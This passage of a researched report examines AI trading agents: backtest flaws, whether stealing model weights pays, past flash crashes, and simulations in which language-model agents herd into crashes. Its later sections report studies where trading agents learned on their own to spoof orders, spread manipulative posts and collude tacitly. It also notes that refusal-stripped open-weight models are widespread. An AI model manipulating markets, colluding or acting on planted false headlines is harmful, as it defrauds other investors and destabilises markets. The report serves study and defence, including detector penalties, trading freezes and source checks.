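A backtest can also give the agent news too early. Suppose a company publishes good results at 4.05 pm, after the market closes at 4 pm. If the researcher matches news to prices by date alone, the agent can use those results to buy at the 4 pm price, before they were published. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule gained 0.32 per cent a trade when he matched by date, but lost 0.07 per cent when it used each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening.

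Another problem is that researchers try many strategies and report the best. Suppose someone combines four models, four sets of instructions and four loss limits to make 64 agents. None has any skill, so each has an even chance of beating the market in a given month. The chance that a particular agent beats it six months in a row is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64.

On average, one of the 64 will have a perfect record. If the agents' results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (63/64)⁶⁴, or nearly two in three. A paper that reported only this agent would make it look brilliant, but it would beat the market in only about three of the next six months. Real variants resemble one another, so 64 of them amount to fewer than 64 independent attempts, but reporting only the best one would still exaggerate its skill.

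*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the designers of FinMem, a well-known trading agent, chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test itself. Contests have a similar problem because the winner gets the attention. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed 11 contests. Business Standard reports that every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

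Many backtests also leave out costs. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, a 2026 paper, notes that many studies assume every order goes through in full at the closing price the agent has just seen. In a real market, the agent would pay the spread and might find too few shares on offer. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce TradingAgents on five stocks over a year. The Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility, fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after.

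Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading agents, and none dealt fully with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of shares, costs or the selection of the best version. The reviewers assessed how well the studies reported their methods, so some of the profits may still be real. In *MemTrial* (2026), language-model agents did worse on one benchmark than a strategy of dividing the money equally among all the investments, even with trading costs set to zero.

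### Why a bigger stake doesn't mean a bigger profit

Suppose a stolen model really could predict prices a little better than other traders. The group in the hypothetical could not become rich just by betting more, because its own orders would move the price against it. A common rule of thumb estimates this impact as

impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume).

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and daily volume is the total amount traded in a day. Wang included this rule in his agents' costs.

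Take a share with a daily volatility of 2 per cent, and a model that expects it to rise by 0.1 per cent. The impact equals the whole expected gain when

2% × √(order size ÷ daily volume) = 0.1%,

so the square root is 0.05 and the order is 0.25 per cent of daily volume. The table shows what happens to orders of different sizes if $1 billion of the share changes hands each day.

| Order | Share of daily volume | Impact | Expected profit |
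|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | $80 |
| $400,000 | 0.04% | 0.04% | $240 |
| $1.11 million | 0.11% | 0.067% | $370 |
| $1.6 million | 0.16% | 0.08% | $320 |
| $2.5 million | 0.25% | 0.10% | $0 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.20% | −$10,000 |

The most the group can expect from this prediction is about $370. It would need about 105 equally good trades a year just to cover the $39,000 cost of running a stolen model during market hours. The group in the hypothetical also traded shares in a small company. If only $10 million of those shares change hands each day, the best order earns $3.70 and the group needs about 10,500 such trades a year.

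The calculation overstates the group's expected gain because it leaves out the spread, the broker's fees and the price impact of selling the shares again. If the sale moves the price as much as the purchase did, the expected gain disappears at 0.0625 per cent of daily volume, a quarter of the earlier figure. The rule is also approximate, and traders usually multiply it by a number fitted to the particular market. It describes orders fed into the market gradually, so it would probably underestimate the effect of dumping shares into a thin order book within a second.

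If a model's predictions were strong enough to double the expected gain to 0.2 per cent, the best possible profit under this rule would rise eightfold, from $370 to about $2,960. The group could also spread its money over more shares. This may be a language model's best chance of making money, since it can read about thousands of companies in a day. But it would need a separate good prediction for each share, because predictions that all depend on technology shares rising amount to a single bet.

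### Renting, downloading or stealing

The fourth claim compares the thief with someone who gets a model lawfully. If the group only wants an agent that trades, it can rent one, as Robinhood's customers already do with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A renter pays for the answers they use and can switch to each new version, while a stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. Stealing the model might well cost more than renting it, given the price of the chips needed to run it.

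Someone who rents a model has to let the developer see what he asks, but he can avoid this by running an open-weight model on his own computers. He can also remove its refusals, and other people have often done so already. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model" has a version without them. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the usual name for such versions.

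A stolen model's remaining advantage is that it may be more capable than the free ones. The Chinese developer Moonshot says its best open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch. Any lead the stolen model has would also be temporary. For example, if free models need eight months to match it and the group spends three months getting its copy to run and trade, the group has five months of advantage before it would have to steal again.

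Even that advantage is worth money only if more capable models are better traders, and there is little evidence that they are. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, found that high scores on general benchmarks did not necessarily lead to better trading. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 situations from their second trial and could not distinguish the quality of their decisions. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the closed Claude Opus 4.7 chose shares best and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 worst. But Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro also did badly, returning 8 per cent while the index gained 37 per cent.

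Public tests may miss profitable agents, because a successful trader would probably keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that when such strategies succeed, "you will not hear about it for a while". Still, the poor results in public contests give a thief little reason to expect a model to trade profitably just because it is good at other things.

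### Reasons to steal a model anyway

Someone planning a fraud has a better reason to avoid renting a model, since the developer might notice his requests, close his account and report him. An open-weight model would give him the same privacy as a stolen one, without a theft for investigators to trace. He would gain from stealing only if his plan needed a more capable model than the open-weight ones.

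A model that is not on sale is more tempting to steal. When many traders can rent the same model, they can all use it to draw the same conclusions from the news, and the price soon reflects them. Wang found that an hour after a headline appeared, any further price movement in its direction was too small to measure. A trader with a model that nobody else could use might find something the others had missed. This is the strongest argument that theft would give a trader an advantage, but it is conjecture, because nobody has shown publicly that an unreleased model can trade better than the ones on sale.

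A thief might do better to steal a trading firm's research than to steal a model. Azhang thinks a language model needs "a very sophisticated harness and scaffolding and data platform" to have even a chance of making money. Moran expects the agents in public contests would do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and better ways of carrying out trades. Such research, if stolen, would also work with a rented model. In Wang's tests, a single instruction to hold 30 per cent cash in uncertain or falling markets reduced one model's average shareholding by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. Someone with a good stolen signal could therefore have an ordinary model follow it, at least until the signal stopped working.

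The weights of a leading model probably have more profitable uses than trading. A competing developer might buy them instead of training its own model. Few buyers would risk paying close to the full training cost for stolen weights, but even 1 per cent of the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would be $780,000. A thief who beat the market by two percentage points would need to invest $39 million to earn an extra $780,000 in a year. A criminal group could also use a model that is good at hacking to steal money directly.

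But a thief can do several of these things at once. If he has already rented the chips for something else, a single trading agent would use only a small part of their capacity and add little to his costs. A thief therefore seems more likely to trade with a model he stole for another purpose than to steal one in order to trade.

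## How automated traders destabilise a market without meaning to

A trading agent that loses its user's money can also harm other people by accident, which would be enough for the fifth claim to hold. In one accident, a single faulty conventional trading program flooded the market with orders. In another, many conventional programs that were working normally pushed prices down together. Language models may be prone to both kinds of accident, but the evidence about them so far comes from simulations.

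### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, old code on its servers caused it to lose more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The trouble started in Knight's order router, the software that takes a customer's order and sends smaller orders to exchanges until it is filled. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg but left its code in place. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched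 it on.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a setting on an order that determines which feature the router uses. Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now switched on the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

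Knight's staff were sent a warning on the morning of the launch. Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed messages of this type as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, about 19,000 trades per order, at a rate of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight's technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the flag switched on Power Peg there too.

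Knight stopped the orders after 45 minutes. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Knight eventually lost about 7 per cent of the combined total.

Knight had limits, but they were not connected to anything that could stop an order. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a limit of $2 million. Knight's main risk monitor showed the growing positions without showing the limits, depended on staff to notice a problem, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

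In 75 of the companies, Knight's trades made up more than 20 per cent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight did more than half of the trading. Some other traders got worse prices as a result and some got better ones, so much of the money Knight lost presumably went to other traders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule.

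### The same fault in a thief's hands

Knight owned its code and had used the router for years, but did not realise what reusing one setting would do. Someone who steals trading code will usually know less about it and may not be able to tell which old features are safe to remove. Adapting the code to their own broker and data also means making changes as ordinary as moving the counter was for Knight in 2005.

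A scaffold could produce a fault similar to Power Peg, although a model's weights contain no forgotten switches of that kind. Suppose an agent decides to sell 500 shares, the broker completes the sale, and the scaffold fails to record it. At the next decision, the model's input still shows the 500 shares as unsold, so even a model that reasons well would order the sale again. An agent that decided once a minute would try to sell 30,000 shares in an hour.

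But the group in the hypothetical could not repeat Knight's disaster on the same scale. Knight had direct access to the exchanges and enough credit to build up positions of $6.65 billion. If each of the group's twelve accounts held $100,000 and could borrow as much again, together they could hold $2.4 million, less than 0.04 per cent of Knight's positions. The broker would reject further orders once the money ran out. A faulty agent in accounts of this size could do serious damage only in shares that few people trade. A trading firm, where stolen trading code is more likely to end up, would have fewer of these constraints.

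### The crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 Flash Crash happened without a fault like Knight's. Worries about Greece had unsettled markets all day, and by 2:40 pm the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down 4.35 per cent (SEC and CFTC, 2010). (The CFTC regulates American futures markets.) Over the next few minutes, the broad market fell by another 5 to 6 per cent and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

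At 2:32 pm Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas, had started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued them at over $4 billion. The program that carried out the sale aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' description quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

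A program that sells a fixed share of the volume will sell more whenever others trade more, even if there are no new buyers, so the rule is less cautious than it sounds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49 per cent of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. They were passing the same contracts back and forth. Total volume must have been about 55,000 contracts, so a program set to sell 9 per cent of it would have had to sell nearly 5,000 more when the fastest traders wanted almost none.

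Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheaper futures and selling shares. Both fell by about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44.

At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how the price started to recover almost immediately and was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55. Some shares went on trading at absurd prices after the pause. The consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. One trade in Apple went through at almost $100,000 a share.

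### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff blamed the combination of a nervous market and a large sell order executed without regard to price. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, thought there was "no one culprit". He pointed out that sellers were having trouble finding buyers before the order reached the market.

In 2015 American authorities said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to fill. Aldrich and his colleagues tested this by comparing orders in the E-mini's order book with later price movements, millisecond by millisecond. They found little or no relation between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and what the price did next, so they thought it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash. They couldn't rule out that some firm's program had reacted to his orders, because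 the firms keep their programs secret.

The same study found a possible cause that nobody had reported before. Around the start of the crash, reports of trades in the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 began reaching the market with growing delays. Prices recovered soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, when these trades started to be marked as late in the data. Traders who suspect their prices are out of date have good reason to stop buying, so the delays may have deepened the crash. Or they may have been only a result of heavy trading, and the study does not settle which.

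Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available offers ahead of slower traders. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, so the programs seem to have done harm by trading as they usually did. In a summary for the London School of Economics, the researchers add that these firms buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall, unlike traditional market makers.

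Another paper with the same title, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. A large seller in one market could then rely only on the buyers in that market.

Most of these explanations are compatible. A big order could have started the fall, fast traders could have accelerated it, and a breakdown in arbitrage could have kept buyers away. The claim about Sarao is the weakest, at least on the order-book evidence. The regulators' account has held up better, and it implies that a simple, lawful program set off the crash by accident.

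The order was worth over $4 billion, though, far more than a group with twelve retail accounts could place. A crowd of small traders could match it only if they all sold at about the same time.

### Why a thousand agents can amount to two

Traders who use the same language model might destabilise a market without meaning to. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown, and researchers have begun to study how similar the models' decisions are.

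*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides each agent's order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the share's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The rest is a residual, which might reflect a recent trend, the tone of the news or the cash the agent has left. Unrelated residuals mostly cancel because some agents buy too much while others sell too much, but correlated residuals add up.

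Suppose there are N agents, each residual has a variance of σ² (a measure of how widely it varies), and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Then

variance of the average residual = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join. The second, ρσ², does not depend on N, so it sets a floor that no number of agents can remove. With a variance of 0.02, the formula gives these results:

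| Correlation | 10 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 + 0.010 = 0.011 | 0.00001 + 0.010 = 0.01001 |

Going from 10 agents to 1,000 reduces the variance of their average error by 99 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 9 per cent if the correlation between them is 0.5. If each agent's error has a variance of 0.02, the average error of two independent agents has a variance of 0.02 ÷ 2 = 0.01, which is about the same as for a thousand agents with that correlation.

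To measure the correlation in practice, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap in value and compared the rest. The single-model variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. Pairs of models that were more capable, judged by general tests unrelated to trading, agreed more closely. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

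The finding about capability is only suggestive. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs contain much less information than 21 independent observations would. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model before comparing the models. This removes some of the randomness in individual answers and probably makes the models look more alike than agents that decide only once. A shared residual isn't necessarily a mistake, since two good traders may react to the same trend for the same good reason.

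The floor can fall even when the correlation rises. If better models raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 but halved the variance to 0.01, the floor would drop from 0.010 to 0.007. Better models create more risk in this way only if the correlation grows by a larger factor than the variance shrinks.

### Good information and bad commentary

Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after another third. Some traders were copies of a single language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved according to

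new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ N,

where δ is larger in a thinner market.

When the language models had sound information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. When every trader was a language model, the price was off by an average of $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model. The models that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and true value had the smallest errors. The agents' similar behaviour did no harm here because they were mostly right.

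The second experiment gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the share's stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models were trading, the average error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. When the commentary was harmless and mixed, all the models tested did so every time.

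The experiment's set-up accounts for much of this result, because the commentary was gloomy and also told the agents to trade on the lower value. If the stated value is $120 and an agent treats this as 25 to 30 per cent too high, it will value the share at between $92 and $96. A market made up entirely of such agents will settle more than $20 too low, because none of them has a reason to pay more. Real markets also contain investors who read different news or have done their own research. The experiment therefore mostly shows that models often follow bad instructions.

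The encouraging result has the same weakness. In every round, the simulated agents received an estimate of the share's true value, which no real trader gets. The price rule also divides by the number of traders, so a thousand identical agents move the price no further than ten would. The simulation can therefore show what happens as language models replace other traders, but not as their number grows, which Ross and colleagues say still needs testing. They ran each condition only three or five times.

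### Four hundred agents and one headline

Wang and Saxena's experiment is more convincing because nobody tells the agents what to do with the news. The experiment builds on their review of 15 academic designs for trading agents, which they rated using FARSIGHT. Four of FARSIGHT's nine measures cover how a design copes with a market shock, and the other five cover security. No design received full credit on any of the four shock measures, and 12 received no credit on at least one. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to answer, and none required both a record of where news came from and a second source before acting on it.

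These ratings are based on what the papers describe, so a control missing from a paper may still exist in a working system. Wang and Saxena also rated the code for the seven designs that have public code, and the two sets of ratings agreed in 39 of 63 cases. Where the ratings differed, the code usually scored better, often only because it couldn't place orders.

To test what might happen without these controls, researchers presented three inexpensive models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, with a position of 300 shares. Some of the situations included an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time they saw the headline, and OpenAI's sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, DeepSeek's model often sold after a large fall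 if it was already losing money, Google's sometimes bought, and OpenAI's did nothing.

The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a $100 share, with agents that followed these measured decisions. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needs. The agents traded against value traders, who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash.

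The headline caused a crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92 per cent with 200. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever of the three models they used. Some agents also made other shocks worse. A large sale by another trader pushed the price down by 9.2 per cent without any agents and by 17.3 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market. The same number of agents using OpenAI's model made no difference to that fall, because this model didn't react to prices alone.

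A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. If someone sells steadily, the price stops falling when the value traders are buying at the same rate, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80.

The large sale was 220,000 shares in five minutes, or 733 a second, for which the formula gives a fall of $9.17. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each within four minutes, they sell 500 a second, and the formula gives $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, about $9.60, probably because the agents' orders arrived in uneven blocks and the market became thinner as the price moved. The crash depends mainly on how quickly the agents sell compared with how quickly others are willing to buy. The experiment measured the agents' reaction to the headline, but the researchers chose the number of buyers.

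For the same reason, faster agents were more dangerous. When the 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the fall grew from 17.3 to 35.9 per cent.

### Which controls removed the effect

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. An automatic freeze blocked all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Hard limits capped each agent's holdings and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3 per cent. A source check stopped agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirmed it. Except in the first row, the table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

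| Set-up | After the fake headline | After the large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The source check did nothing after the outside sale because the agents were reacting to the price, which was real. Hard limits worked less well against the headline. With them in place, 6 per cent of headline runs still ended in a crash because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3 per cent. The freeze worked in both cases without involving the model. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large shares never started in the headline runs because the price fell too gradually.

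The outcome also depended on what an agent did when it reached its limit. In the main test, it stopped trading and kept its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced this with a stop-loss, which sells the shares after a 3 per cent loss, 400 out of 450 shocks turned into a fall of more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. A stop-loss is prudent for one investor, but when a few hundred set the same one, their combined sales can push the price far below what they hoped to get.

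### How far the simulation carries over

The set-up makes a crash easier because every agent owns the same amount of the same share and sells it all in a single order. Wang and Saxena relaxed many of these assumptions one at a time. When agents split their sales into four orders, 200 of them never caused a crash, though 400 still always did. When agents decided at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in only 13 per cent of headline runs, while 600 did so in 97 per cent. More varied behaviour therefore raised the number of agents needed for a crash but didn't prevent one.

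The researchers also tested whether their table of measured decisions was misleading. They had OpenAI's model make a new decision for each agent after the headline, using the simulated prices at that moment. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine runs out of ten, the same as with the table.

It is harder to say whether several hundred agents would ever hold the same thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is about 1 per cent of the agent accounts at Robinhood, but they would all need to follow the same model and each hold $30,000 of the same company's shares. This could happen with a fashionable share but seems unlikely for an ordinary small company.

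By default, Robinhood also asks customers to approve each trade. People see notifications at different times, and some would reject the sale, so their orders would spread out over hours. At 120,000 shares in two hours, or about 17 a second, the formula gives a fall of 21 cents, so the danger comes from customers who have turned approval off.

Real buyers are less predictable than the simulated value traders, which are given the share's true value of $100 and do not panic. In 2010 buyers withdrew when they were most needed, and a similar withdrawal would make a real crash worse than the simulated one. But the company might deny the false report within minutes and bring buyers back. There appears to be no public record of language-model agents causing a flash crash, so nobody can yet check which effect is larger.

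### What theft changes

One stolen copy adds very little to the risk that agents act alike. If 1,000 people already trade with a model and all place orders of the same size, a thief who trades with a 1,001st copy increases the typical size of their combined error by about 0.1 per cent. The group's twelve accounts wouldn't count as twelve extra traders, because they all act on one decision.

Theft could even reduce the correlation slightly, because an unreleased model has no other users who would make the same trades. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a mixture of three models deepened the outside crash to 12.8 per cent, while DeepSeek's model alone deepened it to 17.3 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if Ross and colleagues are right that the most capable models tend to agree regardless of who makes them.

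If someone published the weights of a leading model, as happened with LLaMA, thousands of people could build trading agents on it. If the developer then discovered that the model sells everything after a certain type of headline, it could correct the version it offers to its customers but not the copies. Open-weight models already carry this risk without any theft, so a leak would add to it only if people preferred the leaked model to those.

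The clearer danger is one large, unsupervised account in a market with few buyers. The formula for the simulated market depends on how many shares reach the market each second, whether they come from 400 agents or one. A single trader who sold 120,000 shares, worth about $12 million, in four minutes would push the price down by about $6.25. In a market one-tenth as deep, selling 12,000 shares in that time would have the same effect. The group could hold that many without borrowing, with $100,000 in each of its twelve accounts.

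A lawful trader could make the same mistake, but a thief is more likely to leave a faulty agent running. Knight's senior staff were watching the positions grow and still needed 45 minutes to stop the orders. An agent trading under false names at night may have nobody watching it, and a broker who notices a problem may not have a working phone number for the customer.

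## Market manipulation, collusion and insider trading by AI agents

A trading agent can also do harm because someone wants it to, or because the harm is profitable. The most likely offences are spoofing, spreading false news, insider trading and collusion. Each looks much like something honest traders do every day, so the law depends heavily on what the trader knew and intended, a test that is hard to apply to a program.

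### Four wrongs and their lawful counterparts

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes the American definition of spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The false orders suggest that many people want to buy or sell, and the spoofer profits when other traders respond. Cancelling an order is not an offence in itself. The market maker described earlier lawfully cancels his offer to buy when bad news breaks, because he was willing to buy when he made it.

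Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom American authorities linked to the 2010 Flash Crash, pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. He placed his false orders with a customised version of ordinary trading software. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. His guilt doesn't depend on whether he helped cause the crash, which is disputed, because the offence is defined by the intent behind the orders.

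Spreading false news falls under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against fraud in securities trading. The rule, reprinted in Manabat's *Artificial Insider*, forbids schemes to defraud and untrue statements of material fact (facts that would matter to an investor). The fake Emulex press release of 2000 is a plain example. Its author, Mark Jakob, had bet that the company's shares would fall. He made about $240,000, while the company briefly lost $2.2 billion in market value. Someone who bets against a company and then publishes true bad news about it, or an honest opinion, is within the law. The investors who believed the release and sold were also within the law, as is the agent in the hypothetical if it simply believed the false report.

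Rule 10b-5 also underlies the American ban on insider trading, although it never mentions the term. According to Manabat, the SEC and the courts built the ban out of duties that people owe to each other. A company insider who knows something material that the public doesn't must either disclose it or refrain from trading. In 1997 the Supreme Court extended liability to outsiders who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The defendant, a partner in a law firm, had traded on a client's possible takeover bid. But traders owe no general duty to everyone else in the market, so they may profit from better research or a better model.

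If read literally, the 1997 rule might cover an employee who takes his firm's secret price predictions and trades on them. Prosecutors in Yihao Pu's case relied on trade-secret law instead.

Collusion means that competitors agree to restrain competition and share the extra profit. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) points out that competition law targets agreements between people. The law may therefore not reach programs that produce the same result without agreeing.

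An agent might manipulate a market, collude or trade on inside information because its operator orders it to, because it learns that doing so is profitable, or because an outsider tampers with it or with what it reads. The first case is the simplest in law, since the agent is just the operator's tool. A model may refuse such an order, but only if it recognises what the order is for. An operator might request a cheerful post about a company and separately, perhaps from different agents, request that shares be bought before the post and sold after it. Each request looks innocent by itself. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) studies this problem in a simulated market, where a supervisor has to connect messages, requests and prices over time.

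### Programs that learn to manipulate

Several experiments have tested whether a program trained only to make money will learn to manipulate markets on its own. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, rewarding actions that turn out well.

Byrd's simulated market contained 500 traders who placed orders partly at random, 500 who traded on their own estimates of value, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. He first added a hand-coded spoofer to check that spoofing could work there. It left the fast traders worse off. The slower traders gained slightly, presumably because the fast traders had been exploiting them. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning agent that was rewarded for profit and charged a small fee for each request to the exchange. This agent learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy, even though honest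 trading also made money.

Byrd also found a way to discourage it. He trained a detector on sequences of 20 actions and used its score to shrink the agent's reward:

counted profit = actual profit × (1 − detector's score).

If the detector is 90 per cent sure that it has seen spoofing, a profit of $100 counts as only $10. With this kind of penalty, the agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. A developer or a trading firm could add one, but a thief has little reason to.

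In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) required their agent to start and finish with no shares, so any expected profit had to come from its own effect on prices. In their market, doubling an order raises its lasting effect on the price by only about 7 per cent, so the effects of buying and selling don't have to cancel out, and a trader can sometimes profit from the difference. The agent learned to do this without being told how prices worked. It succeeded at moderate volatility, but at high volatility neither it nor a conventional statistical method could find the opportunity.

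This is weaker evidence of a tendency to manipulate than Byrd's, because the agent had no honest way to make money. Byrd's agent did, although he gave it only a few possible actions, which happened to include everything needed for spoofing.

A learning agent can also learn to use false or slanted news. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) connected such an agent to a language model that wrote social media posts, which another trading program read. The agent was instructed only to maximise its reward and had no information about what its actions meant, but it learned to use the posts to move prices in its favour. One post accused other traders of trying to "pump and dump", meaning to talk up a share and then sell it.

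Unlike these agents, a language model stolen from an AI developer keeps the same weights when a trade makes money, unless the thief trains it further on its trading results. Its instructions are easier to change. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the standing instructions of agents in a simulated market based on how the last round had gone, and the agents' collusion became more stable. An operator who asks only for better results could therefore end up with instructions that encourage collusion, even if he would never have written them himself.

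The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) suggests that trading models might learn that market stress increases their opportunities for profit, and then act to make stress more likely. It adds that collusion or manipulation could emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

This is conjecture, and the same report says that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. In a survey of British financial firms, only 2 per cent of their uses of AI were fully autonomous. A program that learns only from its own trades would have few crises to learn from. A language model has been trained on accounts of many crises, including who made money, so it wouldn't have to discover through trading that crises can be profitable. But it would need enough money to move a market. A year later, the Bank told Parliament that it was working with other countries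 to understand how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The planned tests focus on herding rather than deliberate destabilisation.

### Collusion without an agreement

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the most discussed work on learned misconduct in markets. A small example shows why traders might want to collude and why collusion is difficult.

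Suppose two traders each know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they order raises the price they both pay by $1. If they order a and b thousand shares, the first trader's profit in thousands of dollars is

a × (12 − a − b).

| Orders | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 each | $18,000 | $18,000 |
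| 4,500 and 3,000 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

When the two traders compete, each orders 4,000 shares, and neither can do better by changing only his own order. If both hold back to 3,000, each earns an eighth more. The price then rises by $6 instead of $8, so it is less informative about the share's value, and the people selling to them get $2 a share less. But each trader is tempted to order 4,500 while the other holds back, so the arrangement can last only if something removes that temptation.

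Dou and colleagues simulated a market in which several speculators knew the value of an asset. The speculators traded against a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and investors who ignored information about the asset's value. Each speculator was a program using Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a score for each action in each situation. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing.

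One is the threat of punishment. If the price moves further than cautious orders would explain, the programs go back to competing. In the example, a program that cheats gains $2,250 once but loses $2,000 in every round of renewed competition, so cheating loses money overall if that competition lasts at least two rounds. This works only if random trading is light, because heavy random trading also moves the price and hides the cheating. It also fails if the price already stays close to the asset's expected value.

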